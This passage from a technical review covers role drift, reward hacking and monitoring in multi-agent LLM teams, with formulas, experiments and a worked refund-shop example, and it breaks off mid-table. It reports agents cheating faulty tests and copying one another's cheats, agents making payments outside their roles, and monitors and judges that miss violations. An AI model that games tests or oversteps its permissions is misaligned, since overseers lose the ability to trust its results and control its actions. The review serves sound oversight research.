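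Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the Markov assumption and rejected it. Using the last three states instead of one raised the accuracy of predicting the next state from 75 to 84 percent, although a version of the monitor that used two states caught no more violations. Another 19 runs on Claude Haiku looked similar, but 19 runs are too few to show that a chain transfers between models. Their chains also have no state for a finished run, so they imply that every unsupervised agent eventually breaks the rules. The refund example lacks this state too, which is why it covers only the next five steps.

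A language model could instead predict an action's consequences without recorded runs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tried this with newer models. In digital workflows, letting the predictor block actions raised GPT-5.6 Terra's safety score from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100 but lowered its task completion from 89.8 to 85.2. Across the four models tested, it also increased token use more than sixfold. When agents could ask for a forecast and were free to ignore it, those that asked usually changed their action, but rarely to a safer one.

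Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecasts with irrelevant text. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose by another 3.5 points, but its task completion fell by 10.5 points. Some of the benefit of a predictive guard may therefore come from the interruption itself. The same could be true of Wang and colleagues' household robot, since they report no test with a meaningless warning.

### Contracts that allow time for repair

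Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, builds the distinction between hard and soft constraints into a formal contract. The refund team's contract might look like this:

| Part | Applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The starting state | The order database is available |
| Hard invariants | Every state | Refunds total at most $1,000 |
| Soft invariants | Every state, with time for repair | The order page matches the payment records |
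| Hard governance rules | Every action | Only payers issue refunds |
| Soft governance rules | Every action, with time for repair | Messages stay under 500 tokens |
| Recovery | Soft violations | Update the page, or call a person |

An agent satisfies the contract with parameters p, δ and k if two conditions hold over a session of T steps:

- With probability at least p, every hard constraint holds at every step.
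- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints that hold drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Here δ is the fraction of soft constraints that may be broken at any time, and k is the number of steps allowed for repair. Bensalem and colleagues used δ for statistical confidence instead. If there are ten soft constraints, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, then one constraint may be broken at any time, and if more break, the agent has three steps to repair them.

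The definition still allows long or repeated violations. One soft constraint could stay broken for the whole session without using up any repair time. A run could also alternate forever between three bad steps and one good one, since each breach ends within three steps. The shop should also limit the total number of steps each constraint can be broken.

### What repair adds to the arithmetic

Let q be the chance that a step complies and r the chance that a repair succeeds in time after a violation. The chance that a step causes a violation that nobody repairs is (1 − q)(1 − r). The chance of at least one such failure in T steps is at most the sum of the chances for each step, so

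P(every violation is repaired) ≥ 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

For q = 0.99, r = 0.95 and T = 100, the bound is 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95. Bhardwaj compares this with the 37 percent chance, calculated earlier, that 100 independent steps all comply.

The two figures measure different things. Repair doesn't make clean runs more common, and a run still has one violation on average, so 37 percent remains the relevant figure for a hard constraint.

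Bhardwaj also describes repair as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but only the bound is linear. With independent steps, the true chance is (1 − 0.0005)ᵀ, which still decays exponentially, but more slowly. At T = 2,000 the bound reaches zero and is no longer informative, while the true chance is about 37 percent.

The bound holds even when steps are dependent, but only if the values of q and r are accurate for the team's actual runs. If r is 0.17 instead of 0.95, the bound drops from 95 to 17 percent.

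### What the 1,980 sessions measured

Bhardwaj tested the contracts on seven models from six companies, each acting as a financial adviser. The 1,980 sessions cover four experiments: 420 compare agents with and without a contract, 240 run longer, 720 add hostile or conflicting messages, and 600 remove parts of the contract. GPT-4o-mini judged every reply against 12 constraints.

Except for the last column, the table shows results from the first experiment, which had six replies per session. The last column comes from the longer sessions, which covered four of the models.

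| Model | Hard constraints met, with contract | Without | Soft violations per session, with contract | Without | Repairs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 6.07 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.6% | 91.4% | 6.50 | 0.30 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 6.10 | 0.03 | Not tested |
| Grok-4 Fast | 98.9% | 98.6% | 6.77 | 0.17 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.7% | 5.23 | 0.00 | 50% |
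| Mistral Large 3 | 88.2% | 83.8% | 6.83 | 0.20 | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100.0% | 100.0% | 5.57 | 0.00 | Not tested |

Hard compliance of 88 to 100 percent is a measured rate, not a guarantee about the next session. It is also an average over constraints and replies, which hides how often sessions went wrong. Mistral Large 3 broke hard constraints an average of 4.23 times per six-reply session. The software logged these violations but didn't block them. Mistral did better with a contract than without one, but only the agents with a contract had the rules in their prompts, so the improvement may have come from the prompt alone.

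The soft violations are harder to interpret. Bhardwaj argues that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unseen, and that counts were low in the sessions without a contract because nothing was monitoring them. If so, the comparison doesn't measure behaviour, since a system with no detector reports no violations. But Bhardwaj also says that the same evaluator checked those sessions afterwards. If it did, the agents without a contract broke fewer soft constraints, and the contract made behaviour worse. In either case, the results don't support the claim that contracts improved soft compliance.

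The experiment that removed parts of the contract does not show whether repair works. All four models had exactly the same average number of soft violations and the same drift score with and without repair (6.07 and 0.084 for GPT-5.2). Only a combined reliability score fell without repair, and repair success is one of that score's components. The exact matches are also surprising because the sessions were separate and the models' outputs are partly random.

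### The drift theorem

Bhardwaj's drift score D combines the share of broken constraints with a measure of how far the agent's mix of actions differs from a reference sample. The paper assumes that D changes over time according to

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α raises the score, γ pulls it back, and the last term adds random noise. In the long run the average score settles at α/γ, which is below 1 if γ is greater than α. But D is by definition a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it can't exceed 1 with or without a contract.

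A smaller ratio would be more informative, such as α = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, which would give an average drift of 0.1. This still depends on the equation, which the theorem assumes without deriving it from anything known about language models. In the longer sessions, GPT-5.2's score stayed near 0.083 for eight replies and then climbed to 0.169 by the twelfth. The equation predicts that average drift levels off, so this late climb is evidence against it.

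### When one violation leads to the next

Bhardwaj estimates the success rate of a chain of agents by multiplying the success rates of its agents and handoffs. If five agents each satisfy their contracts 95 percent of the time, and the four handoffs between them each work 98 percent of the time, the chain succeeds 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 71 percent of the time. This assumes that one agent's failure doesn't make another's more likely once the handoff is sound, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that agents sharing a model may break the assumption. Without it, the chain still succeeds at least 1 − 5 × 0.05 − 4 × 0.02 = 67 percent of the time, because its failure rate can't exceed the sum of the individual failure rates. The bigger danger is that an agent behaves differently in a team than it did when tested alone, which would make the 95 percent figure wrong.

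In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured such a change in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty. A cheating agent made the test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

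When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which marked any code that passed the visible tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Some problems may have led more agents to cheat regardless of what they saw, so Vaid also planted cheats in the record. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1.

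Suppose five agents work one after another, each with a 7 percent chance of cheating. If they act independently, the chance that three or more cheat is about 0.3 percent. If the first cheat raises the chance for every later agent to 94 percent, the chance that three or more cheat is about 19 percent. The chance that nobody cheats is 70 percent in both cases, so a test that counts only clean runs would miss the difference.

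Cheating also spread in larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, and the networks did not mark any work as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

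Cheats still influenced other agents after they were caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record didn't mark the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent when it did.

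If one checker on the refund team approves an order without looking at the photograph and the approval goes straight into shared memory, others may copy the shortcut before anyone corrects it. The orchestrator should therefore hold each approval back until it has passed a check. Vaid similarly recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, but hasn't tested whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops other agents from copying it.

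The shop would need to measure the effect with its own models and rules, because all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems and most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

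## Finding out whether agents leave their roles

Vaid could get an exact count of cheats because no honest solution could pass the faulty test. Departures from a role are harder to count. A program can easily detect the refund team's checker making a payment, because the trace contains the tool call, but if the checker starts running the team, the trace contains only ordinary messages.

### Scoring an agent against its role

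The role contract of Paduraru and colleagues lists the actions agent i is allowed to take, Uᵢ, and its obligations, Oᵢ. The checker might be allowed to look up an order, record an approval or rejection, and message the planner. It might be obliged to look up each order before deciding on it and to decide on every case it receives.

The drift score is the share of an agent's steps that fall outside its allowed actions:

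Dᵢ = (steps by agent i outside Uᵢ) / (all steps by agent i)

In the run where the checker paid the last refund itself, it took seven steps:

| Step | Checker's action | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Looks up order 1 | Yes |
| 4 | Approves $420 | Yes |
| 8 | Looks up order 2 | Yes |
| 9 | Approves $310 | Yes |
| 13 | Looks up order 3 | Yes |
| 14 | Approves $150 | Yes |
| 17 | Pays $150 | No |

The checker's score is 1/7, or about 0.14, and the other agents score 0. If the checker had looked up each order five times, its score would have been 1/19, or about 0.05, with the same unauthorized payment. For serious actions, the shop should look at the count as well as the share. It should also score proposed actions, because if a gate blocks the payment and the log keeps only completed actions, the checker's score is 0 even though it tried to pay.

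The score also doesn't measure whether an agent meets its obligations. A checker that approves all three orders without looking them up takes three allowed steps and scores 0. Paduraru and colleagues leave obligations to separate contracts, such as one that requires a verification within a set number of steps before any action with outside effects. They have not yet published an empirical test of either the score or the contracts.

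An agent can also neglect an obligation by doing nothing, so the software needs a record of each agent's obligations. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one graph of what the agents did and another of the work that remains, with a status and an assignee for each item. Every change to the second graph needs evidence from the first, so an agent can't escape a duty just by deleting it. In the photograph exchange, the item "decide order 2" would belong to the checker and have the status "blocked", which would point to the missing photograph tool rather than a careless checker as the cause.

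Neither the score nor this record catches a checker that starts planning in plain text. Suppose it writes to the planner, "Pay order 3 first, give order 1 to the other payer and let order 2 wait." The checker is allowed to message the planner, so its score stays at 0. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) gives real examples in which the agent needed no forbidden tool. A verifier began directing other agents instead of checking a plan, and an agent whose job was to store information recommended the cheaper of two options.

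### Four kinds of departure

| Kind | Example in the refund team | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of permission | The checker calls the payment tool | Code compares the call with the allowed actions |
| Breach of function | The checker plans the work, or approves without a lookup | Code finds the missing lookup; a judge reads the text |
| Change of persona | The checker starts writing as if it were the customer | A judge reads the text |
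| Sensible help | A payer warns the checker that another desk has already refunded the order | A judge who knows the task reads the text |

A catalogue like MAST, with a single label for disobeying a role, groups these cases together even though they need different responses. An agent may breach its permissions gradually, through steps that look reasonable. Li and colleagues describe one form of this as authority drift, where the scope of a delegated task widens. Even then, the gate can block the final call.

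A change of persona may be harmless, or the agent may also stop doing its job. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents negotiate with seller agents. One customer agent told a hotel, "I've saved that offer for you", which is mostly a change of voice. Another, sent to buy battery cells, stopped doing its job and wrote the supplier a formal offer to sell 100,000 of them at $3.20 each.

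Sensible help is the hardest kind of role departure to distinguish from the others, because roles overlap and every agent has to reason, ask questions and use evidence. Keeping too strictly to a role also does harm. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o ambiguous travel and trading requests. The model asked what the user meant when it worked alone, but as the first agent in a pipeline it never asked in any of four scenarios, each repeated three times. In one case, it chose a Springfield without asking which one the user meant. A monitor that penalized every step outside the job description would discourage the clarifying questions these teams needed.

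Some overlap is also there from the start. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, an allocator divided a market report among three workers. A GPT-5 judge found some duplicated work in all 18 trials, and more of it when the workers could see the user's original request. Each agent sent only one message, so it had no time to drift, and the duplication came from how the work was divided. The shop should check an agent's first few steps before attributing its later behavior to the length of the run.

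### A fixed prompt in a growing conversation

Drift is usually explained by the problem Perrier and Bennett warned about, that a fixed role prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence for this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had pairs of chatbots with set instructions talk to each other and found significant drift within eight rounds. They attributed it partly to attention decay, in which the model gives less weight to the original instructions as the exchange gets longer. Their models included LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, so the eight-round figure is now only of historical interest.

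Newer tests show large differences between models. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in 23 models from 10 organizations during long coding sessions. Some models drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed in a test of up to 1,500 steps. Models from the same company differed by nearly 30 percent of the scoring range. Shortening the history didn't reliably undo the drift. This suggests that length isn't the only cause, although a summary of the history could also preserve the altered tone.

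*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reached a different result for coding. It tracked the internal activations of three open models and found that coding conversations generally stayed stable, while drift was most common in conversations about philosophy and therapy. The two studies used different models and measures, and probably sessions of very different lengths. Both measured persona, and the drift in *ContextEcho* was concentrated in identity and tone. A checker whose tone has changed could still check orders properly.

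Maliha and colleagues apply the same explanation to functions, suggesting that an agent surrounded by other agents' planning and retrieval starts to imitate them. In their pilot data, messages that strayed further from the agent's own role also came closer to other roles, with a correlation of 0.76. But they didn't compare short contexts with long ones. Some of the correlation may also come from the method, because a message that leaves its own role's region can land in any of many others.

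So there is good evidence that many models follow their instructions less closely in long conversations, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites several more studies that found this. There is weaker evidence that length itself is the cause, or that attention decay is the mechanism. A developer could test the effect of length by padding the context with irrelevant text while keeping the task at the same stage.

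### Imitating the other agent

The *Echoing* experiments are the most direct evidence of imitation. Shekkizhar and colleagues ran more than 2,500 conversations covering hotel rooms, cars, supplies and medical consultations. In the three sales settings, an agent took on its partner's role in 5 to 70 percent of conversations, depending on the model. The rate in each setting was 64 to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2 to 10 percent for GPT-5. Reasoning models averaged 32.8 percent and the others 37.7 percent, and more reasoning effort made no difference. An explicit instruction to represent only the customer's interests didn't eliminate the problem. Every conversation in the analysis ended in a completed deal, so checking only for completion would have missed every case.

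On average, agents left their roles at turn 7.6, in conversations that lasted 9.6 turns. Conversation length may explain this, but deals also close at about that point. The customer agent in the hotel conversation slipped as it confirmed the booking, which hotel staff would normally do. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 slipped less often than the other models but earlier, around turns 3 and 4.

Customer agents also slipped more than sellers did, which suggests that a model playing a customer falls back into the service role it learned in training. If agents were only copying their partners, both sides should slip about equally. But in these experiments the customer's partner usually had that service role, so it is hard to tell copying from falling back on training. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a similar idea, that without a human partner, a model's character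 settles into whatever its training reinforced most.

Vaid's planted cheats are stronger evidence that agents copy one another, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. But those agents copied a forbidden shortcut, not another agent's job.

### Rewards for leaving the role

Huang and colleagues tested incentives in a simulated warehouse. One agent, the picker, moves items from the shelves to a buffer, and another, the packer, ships them from there. Each agent tries to maximize its own score, earning 10 points for each completed operation and losing 0.1 points for each idle second. The packer is faster, so it keeps running out of items. The agents can't message each other, but both see the buffer, the scores and each other's last action. The prompts name the roles, but no code prevents either agent from doing the other's job.

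With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer did the picker's job in 9 of 10 runs, from the start in 4 and from the second task in 5. With GPT-4o-mini, the packer never did the picker's job in 10 runs, even when its score fell to −18.8, the penalty for 188 seconds of waiting.

Huang and colleagues attribute the switching to the penalty but ran no test without it. The 10 points for picking might have been enough to cause it, since waiting earns nothing. They also suggest that more capable models switch more readily, but a comparison of two models from different companies can't establish that. The difference between the two models' switching rates is too large to be chance, though with ten runs each, the true rates could be as low as 56 percent for Gemini and as high as 31 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

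It isn't clear that the packer did any harm. Only one agent can pick at a time, so the packer might have got in the picker's way, or it might have kept the warehouse moving. The experiment counted every switch as a violation but didn't measure how switching affected the number of items shipped. It does show that a role's name can have little influence when the score rewards something else. If a refund shop rewarded its agents for each closed case, the checker would have the same reason to leave its role and pay refunds itself.

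Training can create a similar incentive. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) studied two pipelines of language-model modules trained together with reinforcement learning. The modules departed from their assigned roles while the accuracy of the final answer kept rising, so a developer who watched only accuracy would miss the change. This kind of drift is in the model's weights, so starting a new conversation wouldn't remove it.

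### Pressure from users

In *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues, 2026), one model played a hostile user, a second played the agent under test, and a third judged the conversation afterwards. The agent was a healthcare assistant, a customer-support agent or a financial adviser. Over ten turns, the user tried to change the agent's role, probe its ethical limits, draw it into contradictions, confuse it, challenge its authority or manipulate it emotionally.

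The main tests used Llama 3.3 70B in all three positions. The healthcare assistant's overall score was 0.84 when the user only tried to change its role, and 0.63 when the user had all six strategies. The score fell from 0.87 to 0.69 for customer support and from 0.85 to 0.66 for the financial adviser. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better than Llama as the healthcare assistant, scoring 0.68 and 0.71 when the user had all six strategies.

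The customer-support agent is the most similar to the refund team, because its rules prohibited unauthorized refund promises. The software detected about one broken rule per ten replies with the single strategy and about 3.5 per ten with all six strategies, based on working back from the published formula.

These scores come from keyword rules, which can mistake a change of subject for a change of role. Role fidelity, for example, is

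0.4 × (replies that break no rule) + 0.3 × (use of role words) + 0.3 × (replies that stay in character)

where each term is a share between 0 and 1. An agent that breaks no rule and never leaves its character, but uses only a quarter of the expected role words, scores 0.775. An upset customer can cause this just by talking about something else. One of the patterns for an unauthorized diagnosis is "you have", which would also match "you have several options". Three experts scored 60 turns, and their role-fidelity scores agreed fairly well with the software's (a correlation of 0.82). But they scored single turns, which can't validate the separate drift measure, because that compares the first half of a conversation with the second.

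Most failures came in the second half. But the simulated user preferred the easier strategies in the first three turns and could use the harder ones only later, so the results can't separate the effect of a long conversation from that of a stronger attack. The study is decent evidence that varied pressure causes more failures than one kind of pressure. The agent under test worked alone, so the results don't show how agents behave in teams.

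### The figure of 73 interactions

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) is the source of the often-cited median of 73 interactions before drift begins. The paper simulated 847 workflows. The simulation modelled the behaviour of agents based on GPT-4 and Claude 3 models and generated the labels for correct and incorrect work. The limitations section may have misled some readers because it mentions data from financial-services applications and 18-month observation windows, but the methods section describes only simulated workflows. The figure of 73 therefore results from the simulation's assumptions, not from measurements of deployed agents.

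Rath's method of measuring drift also affects the number. The stability index uses windows of 50 interactions, so it can't detect much before the 50th, and a quarter of the workflows had crossed the threshold by the 52nd. The index averages 12 measures, and role adherence makes up only about 8 percent of it. If a team started at 0.94, as Rath's control group did, and lost its role adherence completely, the index would still be about 0.86, which is above the 0.85 threshold used to get the figure of 73.

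Rath defines role adherence as the mutual information between agents and task types, which is high when knowing the agent lets you predict the task type. If the checker and a payer permanently swapped jobs, this measure wouldn't change, but comparing each agent's actions with the ones it is allowed would reveal the swap immediately.

### When most alarms are false

Breaches of function in plain text need a judge. Suppose 2 percent of turns are out of role. The judge catches 90 percent of these (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95 percent of the rest (its specificity). Out of 10,000 turns:

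| | Judge raises an alarm | Judge passes the turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of role | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| In role | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms are right, or about 27 percent. In general, if π is the share of turns out of role, the share of correct alarms is

π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))

On a test set where half the turns are out of role, 95 percent of the same judge's alarms would be correct. A developer who tested it only on such a set would greatly overestimate how often its alarms are correct in production.

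Whether 27 percent precision is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reviews each alarm, the judge is useful because it cuts the turns to review from 10,000 to 670. If each alarm stops the run, nearly three in four stops are mistakes. A clean run has 17 steps, so if the judge read every step and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 58 percent of clean runs.

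Catching more of the real departures would hardly raise the share of alarms that are correct. Perfect sensitivity would bring it only to 29 percent, while raising specificity to 99.5 percent would bring it to 79 percent. The shop should therefore use ordinary code to check tool calls and detect missing lookups, and give the judge only the free text.

### Labelling, calibrating and auditing the judge

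The shop first needs people to label turns. These reviewers should see the role contract and the conversation up to the turn they are labeling, but not the judge's verdict. They should mark each turn as "in role", "unclear" or one of the four kinds of departure, because a yes-or-no label would group a helpful warning with an unauthorized payment. Two people should label at least some of the same turns. If they often disagree, the contract is too vague for any judge to apply.

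The choice of turns to label also matters. Shekkizhar and colleagues had reviewers label roughly equal numbers of conversations that their GPT-4o judge had flagged and passed. They report that the judge had a precision of 86.7 percent and caught 95.1 percent of real cases. They describe 150 reviewed conversations, but the percentages fit a sample of 90, in which the judge was right about 39 of the 45 conversations it flagged and missed 2 real cases among the 45 it passed.

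The precision figure is fair, but the recall figure is too high because conversations the judge passed were more common in practice than in the sample. On a separate set, the judge flagged 28 percent of conversations. For every 100 conversations, this gives about 24 correct alarms (28 × 39/45) and 3 misses (72 × 2/45), so the judge caught about 88 percent of real cases. Its specificity was about 95 percent. The judge in the refund example is therefore realistic, though the judge measured here rated whole conversations, not single turns.

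Different judges can also give quite different rates. On that separate set, GPT-4o flagged 28 percent, GPT-120B 38, Claude Haiku 41 and GPT-4.1 46. Based on the human labels, the true rate is about 27 percent, which suggests that the other judges raised more false alarms, though this is uncertain because the sample contained only two misses. Shekkizhar and colleagues instead conclude that GPT-4o may have underestimated the problem.

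Once the shop knows its judge's error rates, it can correct the overall rate of drift:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 2 percent, as it should. But if the specificity were 94 percent, the same 670 alarms would mean a true rate of 0.8 percent, and if it were 96 percent, 3.1 percent. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled in-role turns. With fewer labels, the shop can rank its alarms for review but can't reliably estimate how common drift is.

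Sensitivity is harder to measure because misses are rare. In the example, only 20 of the 9,330 passed turns are out of role, so a random sample of 600 would contain about one. The shop can also plant cases by replacing one of the checker's messages in a real trace with a plan or an unsupported conclusion. Planted cases are probably easier to spot than real ones, so the result is likely to overstate sensitivity.

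The shop can't measure the judge's errors on the same labelled turns it used to improve the judge's prompt, so it should keep a separate set for that. It should rerun the judge on this set whenever it changes the judge, and label a fresh sample whenever it changes the agents or their work. Both sets should include plenty of sensible help, such as the payer's warning about a duplicate refund, because if the judge flags those warnings, the shop will learn to suppress them.

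## Keeping agents in role

Measuring drift shows how often agents leave their roles, but doesn't keep them in role. Many systems rely only on a passage in the prompt for that, which *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) describes as clauses in prose "with nothing to make them bind". Stronger methods exist, but they differ in what they can guarantee.

| Measure | What it acts on | What it can promise |
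|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials and tool lists | Tool calls | No forbidden call takes effect |
| Reminders | The prompt | Fewer breaches |
| Checking and rewriting messages | Finished text | Fewer breaches |
| Changing activations | The model's internal numbers | Fewer breaches, and only with open-weight models |

It makes sense to start at the top and use the other measures for whatever the first one can't reach.

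### Permissions for each agent

According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to every tool, whether or not its task needs that tool. This access let the refund team's checker make a payment. The shop should give the payment tool only to the payers and the approval tool only to the checker.

The gate also has to check who is calling, even if each agent has a shorter tool list, because a model can still try to call a tool whose name it has seen in a message. The orchestrator must attach the caller's identity, since otherwise the checker could get a payment through by claiming to be a payer. The argument for the gate then covers roles too, because the checker can't pay, whatever it outputs.

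*Drift No More* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that declares which tools and information each agent may use. Agents still went outside their scope in 9.3 percent of turns, though that figure may include attempts the system blocked. If it doesn't, the system didn't fully enforce the limits it declared.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five places to limit an agent: the tools it sees, whether the current step needs the tool, the arguments of the call, the data that comes back, and the authority it can pass on. A payment agent, for example, could call the payment tool only for an approved order and the approved amount. It would receive a transaction number but no card details, and it couldn't pass its permission on to another agent.

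Permissions can also enforce some duties. If the gate accepts an approval only when the checker has already looked up that order, the checker can't skip the lookup, though it can still ignore the result.

Separate permissions can fail when agents combine them. In the "confused deputy" problem, someone who lacks a permission gets a program with that permission to act for them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji and Wu, 2026) demonstrates a variant in multi-agent systems. The paper's defence records how information flows between agents and tools, and applies security rules to those flows. In the refund team, a customer's message might lead the planner, which can't pay, to tell a payer that an order is approved. The gate's approval check would block that payment.

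Other combinations of permissions are harder to see. Suppose the planner can edit the amount on an order and the checker approves whatever amount the order shows. Together they can create a false refund, though neither can do so alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations before the system runs, so that the designer can split the permissions or add an approval step.

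### Which reminders work

Permissions can't stop the checker from planning the team's work in ordinary messages. The easiest remedy is to add a reminder of its role to the prompt, which the orchestrator rebuilds at every step anyway.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared several kinds in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them from the student. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. A falling score meant the model was losing its persona.

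Some students got a reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24. Others got one whenever their score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. The short reminder was two sentences telling the model to remember its persona, and the full one repeated the whole persona description. In a further version, another model wrote an instruction about the symptoms that had drifted. Each reminder stayed in the prompt for only one reply.

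| Reminder | Timing | Average score, first to last | Slowing of the decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 to 7.6 | |
| Short | Fixed | 26.9 to 10.9 | 22% |
| Short | When the score drifted | 26.6 to 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 to 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | When the score drifted | 26.2 to 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | When the score drifted | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

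All the reminders slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Sending reminders only after signs of drift worked no better overall than a fixed schedule, and it typically took four or five reminders instead of three. With the full description on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points in intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 in intervals without one, although the fall includes the steep early decline. Because the benefit faded so quickly, the shop could put the full role description near the end of every prompt. The experiment didn't test this, however, and going from three reminders to five helped only slightly.

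The 87 percent figure is less impressive than it looks. The score still fell by 7.7 points, about 6 of them before the first instruction could take effect. The model that wrote the instructions was also given ratings from the questionnaire used to measure the result, so the instructions may have been tailored to that questionnaire.

A persona is also different from a job. In the refund team, a specific reminder to the checker might be "You approved order 2 without a lookup." But if code can detect the missing lookup, the gate can refuse the approval, so specific reminders are most useful for breaches that only a judge can find, and they will be wrong when the judge is wrong.

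### Rewriting messages before others see them

Agent Trajectory Control (ATC), the system from Maliha and colleagues, acts after an agent has written a message but before the other agents read it. It doesn't need access to the model's internals. It handles each message as follows:

1. A small encoder model turns the message and its context into a vector z, a list of numbers that represents what the message does.
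2. ATC compares z with the agent's role subspace. This is a set of directions, 16 per role, that the developer derives from the role description and examples of messages that fit it.
3. It calculates four drift terms and adds them up with fixed weights to get the drift energy E.
4. It computes a target vector inside the agent's own subspace.
5. A model rewrites the message to fit the target and the role contract.
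6. ATC scores the new message and releases it.

The four drift terms are:

- D_out, the squared distance from z to the agent's own role subspace;
- D_leak, the squared length of the part of z that lies in the space of the other roles;
- D_ling, a classifier's total confidence that the message contains kinds of speech the role doesn't allow, such as delegating;
- D_logic, the number of broken prohibitions and unmet obligations.

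The energy is

E = D_out + D_leak + 0.5 D_ling + 0.75 D_logic

For the target, ATC picks the vector z′ in the agent's own subspace that minimises

‖z′ − z‖² + λ‖Qz′‖²

The first part keeps the target close to the original message. The second part discourages overlap with the other roles' work, because Q picks out the component of z′ that lies in their space. The main experiments use λ = 0.5.

Suppose vectors have only two numbers, with the checker's role in the direction (1, 0) and the planner's in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The directions overlap because both roles involve reasoning about orders. If the checker writes, "Pay order 3 first and let order 2 wait", the encoder maps the message to (0.6, 0.8), which is the planner's direction.

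The part of z off the checker's line is 0.8 long, so D_out = 0.64. All of z lies on the planner's line, so D_leak = 1. If the classifier is 90 percent confident that the checker is delegating, D_ling = 0.9. The message breaks one prohibition, so D_logic = 1, and

E = 0.64 + 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.84

The target has the form (c, 0), where c minimises (c − 0.6)² + 0.64 + 0.5 × (0.6c)². This gives c = 0.6/1.18 ≈ 0.51, compared with 0.6 without the penalty. In this example the penalty only shortens the target, but with 16 directions per role it can also move weight away from the directions that roles share.

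Suppose the rewritten message is "Orders 1 and 3 pass my check; order 2 has no delivery record", and the encoder places it at (0.96, 0.28). If it breaks no rules, its energy is 0.08 + 0.64 ≈ 0.72. Even a message exactly on the checker's line would have an energy of 0.36, because the roles overlap.

Maliha and colleagues prove that the target vector is at least as good as a plain projection onto the role subspace, measured by the expression the target minimises. The proof doesn't extend to the rewritten text. A hosted model can't take a vector as input, and they describe its part only as a role-constrained revision. In the published algorithm, ATC releases the rewritten message whatever its final score. A team could hold back messages that still score badly, but the detector can be wrong, so this could block good work.

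### How much ATC improved

Maliha and colleagues tested ATC on three benchmarks. EntCollabBench has company workflows with limited permissions and approvals, MultiAgentBench has varied group tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has real software faults to fix. The strongest alternative was a fixed workflow that sets who speaks when. The table gives task scores in percent, first for that workflow, then for ATC.

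| Team | EntCollabBench | MultiAgentBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
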